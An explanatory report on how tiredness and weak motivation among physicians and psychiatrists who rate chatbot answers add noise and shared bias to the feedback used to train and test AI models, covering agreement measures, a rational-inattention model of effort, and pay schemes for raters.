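# Fatigue and motivation of expert raters as limits on specialist feedback for AI oversight

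## How specialists' judgments train and test AI models

Specialist feedback consists of the judgments that doctors, lawyers, psychologists and other professionals make about AI models' answers. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay these specialists to compare, score and correct answers, then use the results to train models and judge whether they are safe. These specialists, called raters, get tired or care less about the task than developers hope. A physician who approves a dangerous answer at the end of a long evening adds an error to the data, and the stored label looks the same as one from a careful judgment. The damage is hard to estimate because few researchers have directly measured fatigue in specialists who rate AI answers. Much of the evidence comes from related research on medicine, the courts and general online annotation.

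OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 260 physicians in 60 countries have reviewed over 700,000 model answers. Psychiatrists and psychologists rate mental health answers for the biggest AI developers, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026).

### From one judgment to a changed model

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot when to worry about a three-month-old baby's cough, and it writes two answers. One lists the signs that call for a doctor the same day. The other is longer and warmer but leaves out laboured breathing. A physician reads both and picks the first. Preference data are records of choices like this one, in which a person judges which of two or more answers is better.

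The classic way to use specialists' judgments is to train a reward model, a second model that learns from many recorded choices to predict how people would score an answer. The reward model gives each answer a score, and training adjusts these scores until the gap between two answers, *d*, fits the probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one, usually by the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). A gap of 0 means an even chance, and a gap of 1 means a 73% chance. The developer then has the chatbot answer many new questions, scores each answer with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This last step is reinforcement learning, and the specialists never see the answers it rewards. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) also describes a shortcut, direct preference optimisation, which skips the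 reward model and adjusts the chatbot directly on the recorded choices.

For open-ended medical questions, many developers now pass specialists' judgments to the model through a rubric, a written list of criteria. As *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) explains, each criterion is worth a number of points. A judge model marks whether an answer meets each criterion, and a reward function turns those yes-or-no marks into a single number that replaces the reward model's score.

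*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used physicians' judgments to train a small model to answer medical questions. Three physicians independently labeled pairs of model answers to 7,034 medical questions from public collections. They all agreed on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, where the majority decided. A language model, GPT-5.1, then drafted a rubric, or set of scoring criteria, to fit the physicians' choice. One physician revised the draft and another audited the revision, and they repeated this until both accepted the rubric. In training, the small model wrote eight answers to each question, a judge model scored them against the rubric, and the small model was adjusted to make the higher-scoring answers more probable. On the hard part of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, the small model's score rose from 5.2% to 22.9%.

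The physicians' editing accounts for little of that rise. With GPT-5.1's unedited draft rubrics, the same model reached 21.2%, and it scored higher on a separate test of medical safety and ethics than with the edited ones (85.3 against 81.7). But GPT-5.1 had written those drafts to match the physicians' majority choice, so the comparison does not show how the model would have done without any physicians.

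### Tests, filters and release decisions

Developers also use the same kinds of judgment beyond training. Benchmarks such as HealthBench score new models against criteria that physicians wrote. Safety classifiers such as Llama Guard, which are separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, learn from human labels of safe and unsafe text. Judgments also play a role in releases. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Healthcare in January 2026, it pointed to physician-led testing of the underlying models, according to Axios' *ChatGPT unveils new health tool for doctors* (2026). For a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI had one group of physicians write answers and a second group compare them with the model's, over 3,500 reviewed responses. The second group rated the model's answers higher.

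Specialists' labels are also used to check automated graders, which now do most of the scoring. *MeditronFO* (2026) compares the language model Gemma-4-31B with physicians on 29,511 judgments of whether an answer met a criterion. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, the model's agreement with the physicians was 0.698, and the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.672. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) argues for this kind of comparison. Because experts reasonably disagree, it proposes that a grader should have to match the level of agreement among experts rather than a supposed single truth.

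Agreement between physicians is a flawed benchmark for an automated grader when the physicians are careless. Random mistakes by either physician lower their agreement with each other, while the grader's agreement with a physician is reduced by only one person's random mistakes. The more carelessly physicians label, the better the grader looks by comparison.

### Why specialists, and why a few of them matter so much

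Most people can tell whether a medical answer is clear and polite, but it is harder to tell whether it is right. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had four physicians judge the accuracy of a language model's answers to 150 patients' questions, then showed a selection to 300 lay people alongside answers from doctors. The lay participants found the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' own, and many said they would follow the advice. The model was an early one (the physicians put 44% of its answers in the low-accuracy group), so the study is a poor guide to how often current chatbots err. It still suggests that lay people may not notice the errors.

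Fluent explanations make the problem worse. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma from harmless moles in photographs, with and without AI advice. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points when it was a bare prediction and by 21.1 points when it came with a language model's explanation. The accuracy of 153 primary care physicians held steady under wrong advice, but they had a different and harder task, naming skin diseases in free text, so the difference between the groups can't be attributed to expertise alone. The 320 medical students who did the physicians' task are a better comparison. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes them as noticeably more deferential to wrong advice than experienced doctors.

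Even the experienced doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. This matters for feedback because raters usually read a model's answer before working out what it should have been.

Lay and specialist labels differ in practice, though less than one might expect. In Lyu and colleagues' data, each physician agreed with the original users 60 to 64% of the time. The split between the physicians' unanimous and two-to-one votes implies that two physicians agreed with each other about 70% of the time.

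Specialists are expensive, so developers try to get more use from each judgment. Jafari and colleagues point to work in which around 1,000 well-chosen examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialised task. Lyu and colleagues used 111 physicians for a total of 632 hours, at a cost of $15,173. If those hours cover every step, the physicians spent about five and a half minutes per question on three comparisons, a review and an audit. The team then condensed the rubrics into 119 general principles, from which a model wrote criteria for 16,872 further questions that no physician had to label. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) likewise reuses general health rubrics as rewards, with results competitive with those from rubrics that people write case by case. *ConRub-Med* (2026) goes further by having language models write the criteria, and two medical experts judged their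 quality. A mistake by one of two experts, or in one of 119 principles, can affect a great many answers.

### How to measure agreement

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which different raters give the same item the same label. The simplest measure, percentage agreement, is the share of items on which two raters match, and it is easy to misread. Take 100 answers that two physicians each mark as pass or fail. Each passes 77, and they agree on 78. Had they handed out the same number of passes at random, both would have passed 0.77 × 0.77 = 59.3% of the answers and both would have failed 0.23 × 0.23 = 5.3%, so chance alone yields agreement on 64.6%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was achievable beyond chance:

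(78 − 64.6) / (100 − 64.6) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The 78% agreement consists of 66 joint passes and 12 joint fails, and the physicians split on the other 22 answers. Of the 23 answers that one physician fails, the other fails only 12, and the failed answers are the ones that matter for safety. The example resembles real data. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports a pass rate of 77% and disagreement on 22.5% of cases.

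If one of the physicians were replaced by someone who passed every answer without reading it, percentage agreement would fall only from 78% to 77%, while kappa would drop to zero. However, kappa also depends on the pass rate. If each physician passed half the answers, the same 78% agreement would give a kappa of 0.56, so kappas from different tasks are not directly comparable.

When raters score answers on a scale, such as 1 to 5, researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the answers. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists score answers about mental health and found a value of 0.269. About 27% of the variation reflected differences between the answers, and the rest came from disagreement between raters and measurement error. By the convention they follow, a value under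 0.40 is poor and a value of 0.75 or more is excellent.

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among raters as one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, handles missing ratings, and on an ordered scale can treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. Krippendorff's rule is that values below 0.67 are too low to support conclusions. A value below zero means that raters disagree more than they would by chance, as when one scores high wherever another scores low.

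### Three kinds of noise

All these figures can be low for different reasons. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divided unwanted variation in professional judgment into kinds. To illustrate these kinds, suppose two raters score the same four answers out of 10, then score them again some weeks later.

| | Rater A, first time | Rater A, second time | Rater B, first time | Rater B, second time |
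|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Answer 2 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Answer 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Answer 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 7 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Level noise is a stable difference in raters' overall strictness. Across both sessions, A averages 6.5 and B averages 5.5. Pattern noise is a stable difference in how raters respond to particular cases. A is more lenient overall but scores answer 3 two points below B in both sessions. Occasion noise is variation in one rater's judgment of the same case at different times. For example, A gives answer 4 an 8 in the first session and a 4 in the second. Temporary fatigue would show up as occasion noise, but so would the effects of mood, distraction or the preceding case.

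If the developer had paid only for the first session, answer 4 would show a gap of four points, the widest in the table, and a reader would conclude that the two raters hold different views. But in the second session, on another day, A agrees with B. Most data on AI answers don't include a second rating by the same person. In the psychiatrists' study each rater scored each answer once, so Jafari and colleagues could not measure self-consistency, the extent to which one rater gives the same item the same label on two occasions.

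Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate pattern noise from occasion noise in HealthBench either. They attribute 2.4% of the variation in physicians' labels to level noise and 15.8% to the criterion being applied. They describe the remaining 81.8% as pattern and occasion noise combined. That figure overstates the noise. Their model has no term for the individual answer, so the 81.8% also includes real differences in quality between answers.

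Researchers can also look for fatigue by recording when a rater gives each label. If the software presents answers in random order, they can compare labels from the first hour with labels from the fourth without showing any item twice. Without random order, the later cases might simply be harder. This comparison can also detect fatigue that repeated items miss. A tired rater may fall back on a default label, the one a person gives when spending little effort on a case, and appear consistent by giving the same bad answer both times.

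If a data set has no repeat ratings or rating times, the effects of fatigue cannot be distinguished from ordinary disagreement, so fatigue can limit specialist feedback without being detected. Published accounts rarely include the data needed to check for it. OpenAI's announcement about its 700,000 reviewed answers gives no agreement rate, repeat ratings or session lengths. Jafari and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Stephen Casper and others, which found that most major papers on learning from human feedback omit agreement statistics.

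### Four causes of the same symptom

Physicians may enter the same label in the data for different reasons. In the example of the baby's cough, suppose one physician fails the answer that leaves out laboured breathing and another passes it. The one who passed it may have been rating for three hours and missed the omission because of fatigue, a change in performance or in willingness to make an effort that comes with time on task or lack of rest. Or the physician may have started the session fresh but skimmed because the pay was the same either way. The physician may instead be a surgeon who has not treated an infant in twenty years and does not know that the sign matters. Or the physician may have read every word and know the sign well, but think it is better for a chatbot to send every parent of a coughing infant to a doctor than to hand out a checklist.

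In principle, further evidence can distinguish fatigue, low motivation, lack of skill and principled disagreement. Errors from fatigue should increase over a session and decrease after rest. Low motivation should show from the first item, in very short reading times and many default labels, and should improve with pay or checks on the work. Errors from lack of skill cluster in particular kinds of case and persist despite rest or pay. They appear as pattern noise if the rater holds a fixed misconception and as occasion noise if the rater is guessing. Principled disagreement is also stable, but the rater can give reasons for it. One of the psychiatrists gave nearly every answer a low mark for professional boundaries, and explained in an interview that a good mark required the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional.

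A break would help the tired physician but would not change the other three labels. Jafari and colleagues doubt that the principled label should even go to adjudication, in which discussion or a further expert settles a disagreement, because one specialist would have to give up a defensible clinical view. Fatigue and low motivation are the hardest pair to separate because tiredness itself makes people less willing to try. A bored expert and an exhausted one can both produce a run of quick passes at eleven at night, and telling them apart requires their labels from the next morning.

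## What a theory of effort predicts about tired or unmotivated raters

Tired and unmotivated raters produce labels that look alike, and rational inattention, a theory from economics, explains why. In this theory, people choose how much attention to give, so a rater keeps reading closely only as long as a better judgment seems worth the effort. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, applied the theory to nurses on a Swedish medical advice line. They assumed that fatigue makes information harder to take in, so a tired nurse would gather less of it and rely more on beliefs held before the call.

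### The formula

In 2015 the economists Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out how a person chooses under these conditions. The probability of choosing label *a* is

P(*a*) = *w*(*a*) · exp(*u*(*a*)/λ) / Σ *w*(*b*) · exp(*u*(*b*)/λ)

The sum runs over all available labels, so the probabilities add up to 1. The prior weight *w*(*a*) is how often the rater gives that label across all cases of this kind. The payoff *u*(*a*) is what the label is worth to the rater in this case, counting pay, professional pride and the fear of losing the contract. The last term, λ, measures how taxing attention is. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) defines it as the payoff a person gives up for each unit of information. When λ is close to zero, the rater nearly always finds the best label. When λ is very large, the rater ignores the facts of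 the case and gives each label as often as its prior weight implies.

Fatigue raises λ, the effort that attention takes, and weak motivation shrinks *u*, what the rater has at stake. The formula depends only on their ratio, so halving *u* has the same effect as doubling λ. A rested physician who cares half as much will produce the same pattern of labels as a devoted one whose λ has doubled, and a developer could not tell them apart even with a million labels from each. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves a broader version for comparisons between pairs of answers. Many different combinations of answer quality, attention and default leanings fit any set of choice probabilities, so a developer cannot identify the right combination from the choices alone.

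Andersson and colleagues derived two predictions from the theory. Tired nurses should more often give their personal default, the urgency rating they most often give to that type of call. They should also give higher ratings on average, because "urgent" is a safe choice when a nurse can't rule out something serious without more questions. The nurses' records supported neither prediction. The second prediction also depends on which label is safe and easy, which the theory doesn't specify. For a physician rating a chatbot, that might be "pass", because it requires no written explanation, or "fail", because nobody will blame the physician if a patient comes to harm. The theory also doesn't predict whether tired people work faster. Andersson and colleagues point out that a tired nurse might ask less and end a call sooner, or take longer to absorb each reply and end it later.

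Laboratory tests support the general idea better than the exact formula. *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2023) found that people pay more attention when more is at stake. But the formula measures the effort of learning something by how much it reduces uncertainty, in the sense of Claude Shannon's information theory, and the experiments contradicted that assumption. A more flexible version fitted better, partly because it allows some facts to be harder to tell apart than others. That matters for raters, since a missing warning sign is harder to notice than a rude tone. *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy* reports an experiment in which mistakes responded less to incentives than the formula implies. If raters behave the same way, extra pay will improve accuracy less than the calculations below suggest.

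### One comparison, three levels of fatigue

In the earlier example of two answers about a baby's cough, the longer, warmer one leaves out laboured breathing. If choosing the better, shorter answer is worth 1 unit more to the physician than choosing the other, the formula gives the odds of a correct choice as the prior odds multiplied by exp(1/λ).

If the physician has no prior leaning, the prior odds are 1. At λ = 1 the odds of a correct choice are 2.72 to 1, or 73%. If the physician instead leans towards longer answers, with a prior weight of 0.7 on the longer one, the prior odds in favour of the better, shorter answer fall to 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. Multiplying by 2.72 gives 1.16, so the physician chooses correctly only 54% of the time. The table gives the chance of a correct label at three values of λ, for one rater and for a majority vote of three independent raters with the same λ and leaning.

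| Cost of attention | No leaning, one rater | No leaning, majority of three | Leaning to the longer answer, one rater | Leaning to the longer answer, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 88% | 96% | 76% | 85% |
| λ = 1 | 73% | 82% | 54% | 56% |
| λ = 2 | 62% | 68% | 41% | 37% |

Without a leaning, tired raters make random mistakes, and a vote corrects some of them. At λ = 2, a panel of 101 such raters would be right more than 99% of the time. With the leaning, each rater at λ = 2 is wrong more often than right, and a panel of 101 would choose the better answer about 4% of the time. The pull of the better answer exactly balances the leaning at λ ≈ 1.18. Adding raters makes the vote more accurate below that value, though slowly when λ is close to it, and less accurate above it.

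A developer who pays for three votes per item is therefore relying on the raters' careless habits being different. Physicians who trained in similar hospitals, read the same instructions and use the same interface may well share those habits. High agreement doesn't show that the raters were careful, because raters who fall back on the same habit also agree.

These figures hold the prior weights fixed to keep the arithmetic simple. In the full theory the weights also depend on λ, because a rater who finds reading more of an effort will plan to read less and follow the habit more. Suppose the physician believes that the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, with a gap of 1 either way. When the shorter answer is in fact better, the chance of a correct label is then 70% at λ = 0.5, 16% at λ = 1, and zero above λ = 1.18, where the physician stops reading and always picks the longer answer.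 *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) describes this as a general feature of the model: some options get a prior weight of zero, and the person never chooses them, whatever the facts. If the physician's belief is accurate, always picking the longer answer gives the right label on 70% of pairs and might pass a casual check, but it gives the wrong label on every pair in which the longer answer is the dangerous one.

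### What the reward model learns from tired raters

When raters have no prior leaning, the formula for two options is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers use to train reward models. The score gap that the reward model learns is therefore the true gap divided by λ. For the cough answers, the learned gap is 2 when the raters are fresh and 0.5 when they are tired.

If every rater were equally tired on every pair, all the gaps between answers would shrink by the same factor and the ranking would stay the same, but the developer would need more labels. Xing shows that when attention is low, the information in each label falls with the square of λ, so doubling λ requires about four times as many labels to establish which of two answers is better.

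A shared leaning is more dangerous because the Bradley–Terry model can fit it completely. The leaning towards the longer answer subtracts 0.85 from the learned gap, which becomes 1.15 at λ = 0.5, 0.15 at λ = 1 and −0.35 at λ = 2. At λ = 2, the reward model therefore gives a higher score to the answer that omits laboured breathing. If the leaning works like a fixed bonus for length, the model will fit the data perfectly and no statistical test on the labels will detect the leaning.

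Raters can also be more attentive to some pairs than to others. In an example from Xing, with physicians added, answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Fresh physicians compare B with C and choose B 88% of the time. Tired physicians compare A with B and A with C, and choose A 60% of the time in each case. Each majority is correct, but if every pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A because B's wide margin over C outweighs A's two narrow margins.

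Xing looked for traces of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two AI models. If a single score per model explained the votes, the preferences around any loop of models (A over B, B over C, C over A) would cancel out. In 15,001 decisive votes on 32 models, about 4.2% of the variation came from loops that did not cancel, against 2.5% expected from sampling error alone. The mismatch is small, and uneven attention is only one possible cause, since pooling many people and many kinds of question can also produce circular preferences. The visitors were also not specialists.

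Xing's most useful distinction for safety is between pairs that are hard to compare because the answers are close in quality and pairs that are hard to compare because the difference is hidden. A 50–50 split among physicians could mean that two answers are equally good, or that one contains a serious error that few of them found. The reward model treats both cases as a gap of zero between the answers.

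### Paying for effort that nobody sees

If weak motivation shrinks *u*, a developer might try to raise *u* with pay, but the developer sees only the label and not the thought behind it. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which an employer sets a pay rule and the worker then chooses how much effort to make under it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model preference rating this way in *How Humans Help LLMs*. Their rater judges a share η of the pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Raising η takes effort, and each further increase takes at least as much effort as the last. They name exhaustion as one source of bad labels, which fits the model because a tired rater finds any given η harder to reach.

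Hourly pay is the same for careful and careless work, so *u* consists only of what the physician brings to the work, such as conscience, interest in the cases or hope of another contract. Physicians can game hourly pay by working slowly or leaving the page open. Piece rates penalize slow reading. At $10 a comparison, a physician who takes five minutes over each one earns $120 an hour, while one who takes two minutes earns $300. Each extra minute spent checking a dose delays the next fee, so a piece rate effectively adds money to λ.

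To reward care itself, the developer has to measure it. The obvious way is to have another expert check a sample of each rater's labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated the minimum error of any such check, using four public sets of preference data. On three of them, it took between 100 and 500 checked labels to separate careful raters from less careful ones with reasonable confidence, because many of the pairs were so close that careful people would disagree anyway. For a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, that is 10 to 50 percent of a week's work. A developer with enough experts to check that many labels could have them do the labeling instead, but would then need someone to check their work. With specialists, the developer has this problem from the start, because the raters are already the experts.

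#### Bonuses on items with known answers

A cheaper method is to hide some items with known answers, often called golden questions, among the ordinary ones and pay a bonus for getting them right. How the bonus depends on the score matters more than its size. A threshold bonus, which pays a fixed sum for reaching a pass mark, gives raters the most reason to improve when they are close to the mark. Raters far above or below it gain almost nothing from a little more care. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the developer adds test items, the score becomes a more accurate measure of effort, so a rater can safely cut effort to just above what the pass mark requires.

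Liu, Wang and colleagues compare a threshold bonus with linear pay, which rises steadily with the score. They measure the developer's loss relative to the ideal case in which effort is visible. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* under linear pay, where *n* is the number of checked items, but only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) under a threshold bonus. Going from 100 checked items to 400 would cut the loss to about a quarter under linear pay and to about 44% under a threshold bonus. The result assumes that raters dislike risk and can fine-tune their effort, and the second assumption seems doubtful for an exhausted rater.

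Raters can also game the test items if they recognise them. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using a few tens of items, up to about a hundred, and making them look like the rest of the work. They tested the second recommendation with 90 paid raters recruited through Prolific. Some raters got realistic pairs with clear answers, and others got pairs that included an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Raters who missed at least one test item also did worse on the ordinary pairs, and the difference was larger with the realistic items. The experiment is better evidence on how to spot careless members of the public than on how much a bonus improves a specialist's work.

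Good test items need clear answers, so they are a poor sample of the hard cases. When the longer answer is worse, the tired physician with λ = 2 and a leaning towards longer answers is still right 76% of the time on a pair with an obvious gap of 4, but only 41% of the time on the cough answers, where the gap is 1. A bonus for obvious items can therefore go to someone who misses most of the subtle errors. Liu, Cai and colleagues choose the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident, and suggest that human experts could filter the list. Without that filter, a reward model that had already learned to favour long answers could produce a biased answer key, and careful raters would lose money for disagreeing with it.

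#### Hidden repeats

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose a different check that needs neither experts nor known answers. The developer shows a rater some pairs twice and pays for consistency. Suppose a fully careful rater reverses 5% of choices on a second viewing. Someone who is careful on 80% of pairs and flips a coin on the rest will be consistent on 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86% of repeats. By a standard calculation, telling these two raters apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction would take roughly 100 repeats, or more than eight hours of a specialist's time at five minutes a comparison.

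The calculation assumes that careless raters choose at random. Under rational inattention, they fall back on a default instead, so a bonus for consistency would pay the most to a physician who always picks the longer answer. Measuring consistency could still catch raters who click at random, and the developer could look for defaults separately by checking how well length or position alone predicts a rater's choices.

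#### Payment for agreement with peers

The last group of schemes pays raters according to how their labels relate to other raters' labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces these schemes to work from the early 2000s on drawing out honest opinions when nobody can check the truth. The simplest version pays whenever two raters give the same label, which can reward them for not reading. The two careful physicians described earlier each passed 77% of answers and agreed on 78%. If they had passed everything unread, they would have agreed on 100% and earned a larger bonus.

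Newer schemes pay for correlation instead, so a rater who gives every answer the same label earns nothing extra. But two raters who always choose the longer answer can still earn the extra pay, because their labels vary from pair to pair and match perfectly. They could both settle on length without communicating, because it takes less effort to judge than medical accuracy.

Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, also point out that the usual proofs show only that honest raters get the highest score on average. A rater who needs to reach a threshold for a bonus cares about the chance of reaching it, and a dishonest strategy with a lower average might offer a better chance. They define a stronger standard, under which honesty gives at least as good a chance as dishonesty of reaching any given score. No existing scheme met this standard without strong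 assumptions, but theirs does for yes-or-no labels.

Many of these proofs also assume that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers and labels are distributed. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer scores to test and train language models, calls this assumption the biggest barrier to practical use. It proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can replace the assumption, but specialist panels are often neither large nor diverse. If one of three psychiatrists marks down nearly every answer for a reason the other two don't share, paying for agreement would mostly pressure that psychiatrist to give up a considered view.

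Some raters may care more about influence than money. If the developer averages three ratings, a physician who is 70% sure that an answer is dangerous can move the average further by claiming to be certain. Hao and Duan (2026) study this kind of exaggeration in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*. Their remedy gives more weight over time to raters whose reports turn out to be accurate, and they prove that raters then do best by reporting honestly. Their main example is traffic, where detectors in the road later confirm who was right. Advice about a cough can rarely be checked so clearly, and the developer is asking physicians because it has no such check.

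### Why people tire at all

Rational inattention takes the rise in λ as given. Psychologists disagree about what causes it, and their theories predict different effects of rest, pay and variety.

The oldest popular account treats fatigue as the loss of a resource. *Emotion Regulation, Effort and Fatigue* summarises psychologist Roy Baumeister's version, in which all deliberate self-control draws on one limited supply. In its strict form, this account implies that a physician who has spent the day calming anxious patients will start an evening of rating already depleted, and that rest would restore the supply but more money would not. It is hard to say what the resource is, a question that *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* takes up.

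In cost–benefit accounts, people withdraw effort because something else has become more attractive. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* lists several possible costs, including energy, the unpleasantness of effort itself and opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the mind could be doing. The opportunity-cost version comes from Robert Kurzban and colleagues. *Feeling the force* explains that the alternative can be as modest as daydreaming, which is always available and immediately pleasant. Demanding tasks have a higher opportunity cost because they leave less room for it. If the reward is fixed, the balance of cost and benefit worsens over time, so people reduce their effort. This implies that a higher fee late in a session should make raters more careful again, and that a physician with a full clinic and a family at home faces a high λ from the first item. Kurzban's account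 covers tiredness from mental effort, which it distinguishes from the effects of lost sleep, though a doctor who rates answers after a night on call may have both.

Boredom is a third possible explanation. *A review of visual sustained attention* covers the vigilance decrement, a fall in people's detection of rare targets as time on task increases. According to one group of theories, detection falls because the task demands too little. The task becomes automatic, the person loses track of the goal, and their mind wanders. On this view, raters are most likely to miss an occasional dangerous answer in a long run of easy, acceptable ones. Harder or more varied items should help, whereas the other two explanations predict that harder items tire people sooner.

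A developer could test these ideas by offering some raters an unannounced bonus in the fourth hour and giving others a different kind of task. If the bonus restores accuracy, that supports the opportunity-cost account. If only the new task does, boredom looks more likely. If neither helps but a night's sleep does, the evidence favours depletion. *Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making* describes a model by Robert Hockey in which tired people can keep up their performance on goals they value by trying harder, but find it uncomfortable. This complicates the test, because a bonus might then restore accuracy even in someone whose resources had declined. Hockey's model also implies that conscientious specialists could feel exhausted for hours before their labels got worse.

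### The size of λ

The theory predicts whether accuracy rises or falls as raters tire, but not by how much. The size of the effect depends on how much λ changes over a session, which the formula doesn't determine. To estimate that change, researchers have to vary the stakes or raters' fatigue on items with known answers and measure how accuracy changes.

Xing illustrates how much people can differ with an existing experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap was known. The most sensitive participant responded about six times as strongly to a given gap as the least sensitive, which is equivalent to a sixfold difference in λ. That figure reflects eyesight and effort as well as attention, and it compares different people rather than the same people fresh and tired. Response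 times averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds at the widest gap. The choices contained almost no information about the size of the gap, so Xing suggests that annotation platforms release the timings they already collect.

Whether fatigue is a serious or negligible problem for specialists depends on how much it changes λ. If an evening of rating raised λ from 0.5 to 2, a physician with no leaning would go from 88% correct on the cough answers to 62%, a drop that any decent study would detect. If it raised λ from 0.5 to only 0.55, accuracy would fall from 88% to 86%, and a study would need about 4,000 labels from fresh raters and another 4,000 from tired ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

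## How far clinicians agree when they rate AI answers

Random mistakes make raters agree less, so low agreement may be a sign of tired or careless work. Several teams have measured agreement among clinicians who rate AI answers, and their results range from barely above chance to about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. Fatigue could explain part of that range, but so could the questions the clinicians had to answer.

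### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

The lowest figures come from the three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues. The team wrote 90 messages from imaginary people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and ADHD, varying the severity of the problem and how openly the person described it. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered every message. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, practising on spare examples and discussing where their scores differed. Each then scored all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model wrote each one.

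| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Rater A's average | Rater B's average | Rater C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
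| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All eight correlations are well within the "poor" range. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the overall figure from 0.269 to 0.525. If additional psychiatrists disagreed as much as these three, a developer would have to average scores from nine psychiatrists to reach 0.75 overall, and from 32 to reach it on boundaries, the factor that covers whether a chatbot makes its own limits clear.

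The psychiatrists differed most over answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts. Scores on those answers differed from the three psychiatrists' mean by an average of 0.60 points, compared with 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues found that the gap between suicide and ADHD was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.022). However, they compared categories near opposite ends of a ranking of ten, where the gaps produced by chance alone are largest.

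After the rating, the team interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Rater A looked first for direct harm and tended to pass any answer that avoided it. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and marked down answers that were safe but cold. Rater C wanted answers to take account of the user's culture and circumstances and to be open about what an AI can't know. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreements come from three legitimate clinical outlooks, which more training would not reconcile.

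A later poll gives this reading some support. According to Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*, the team asked more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting to rate answers, and the psychiatrists split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. They hadn't just worked through 360 answers, so a long rating job can't explain their disagreement. But it is unclear how the team chose the answers for the poll, and a speaker presenting these findings would naturally pick disputed ones.

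### A principle or a default label?

The argument that the raters had three different outlooks depends largely on their boundaries scores. Rater C, the psychiatrist who wanted chatbots to state explicitly that they were AIs, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. A psychiatrist who had stopped reading and clicked 2 out of habit would have produced almost the same scores.

The wording of the scale supports the principle. A 2 is for an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role, along with advice to see a professional when needed. If few answers contained such a statement, as Rater C recalled, then low marks were close to the literal reading of the scale, and Rater A's 170 scores of 4 need explaining. Rater A told the interviewers that a chatbot sets proper boundaries if it doesn't claim to be therapy and suggests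 professional help. An answer that does this without a disclaimer fits neither level, because each level combines two separate questions. Some of the apparent disagreement over clinical philosophy may therefore come from using one number to score both questions.
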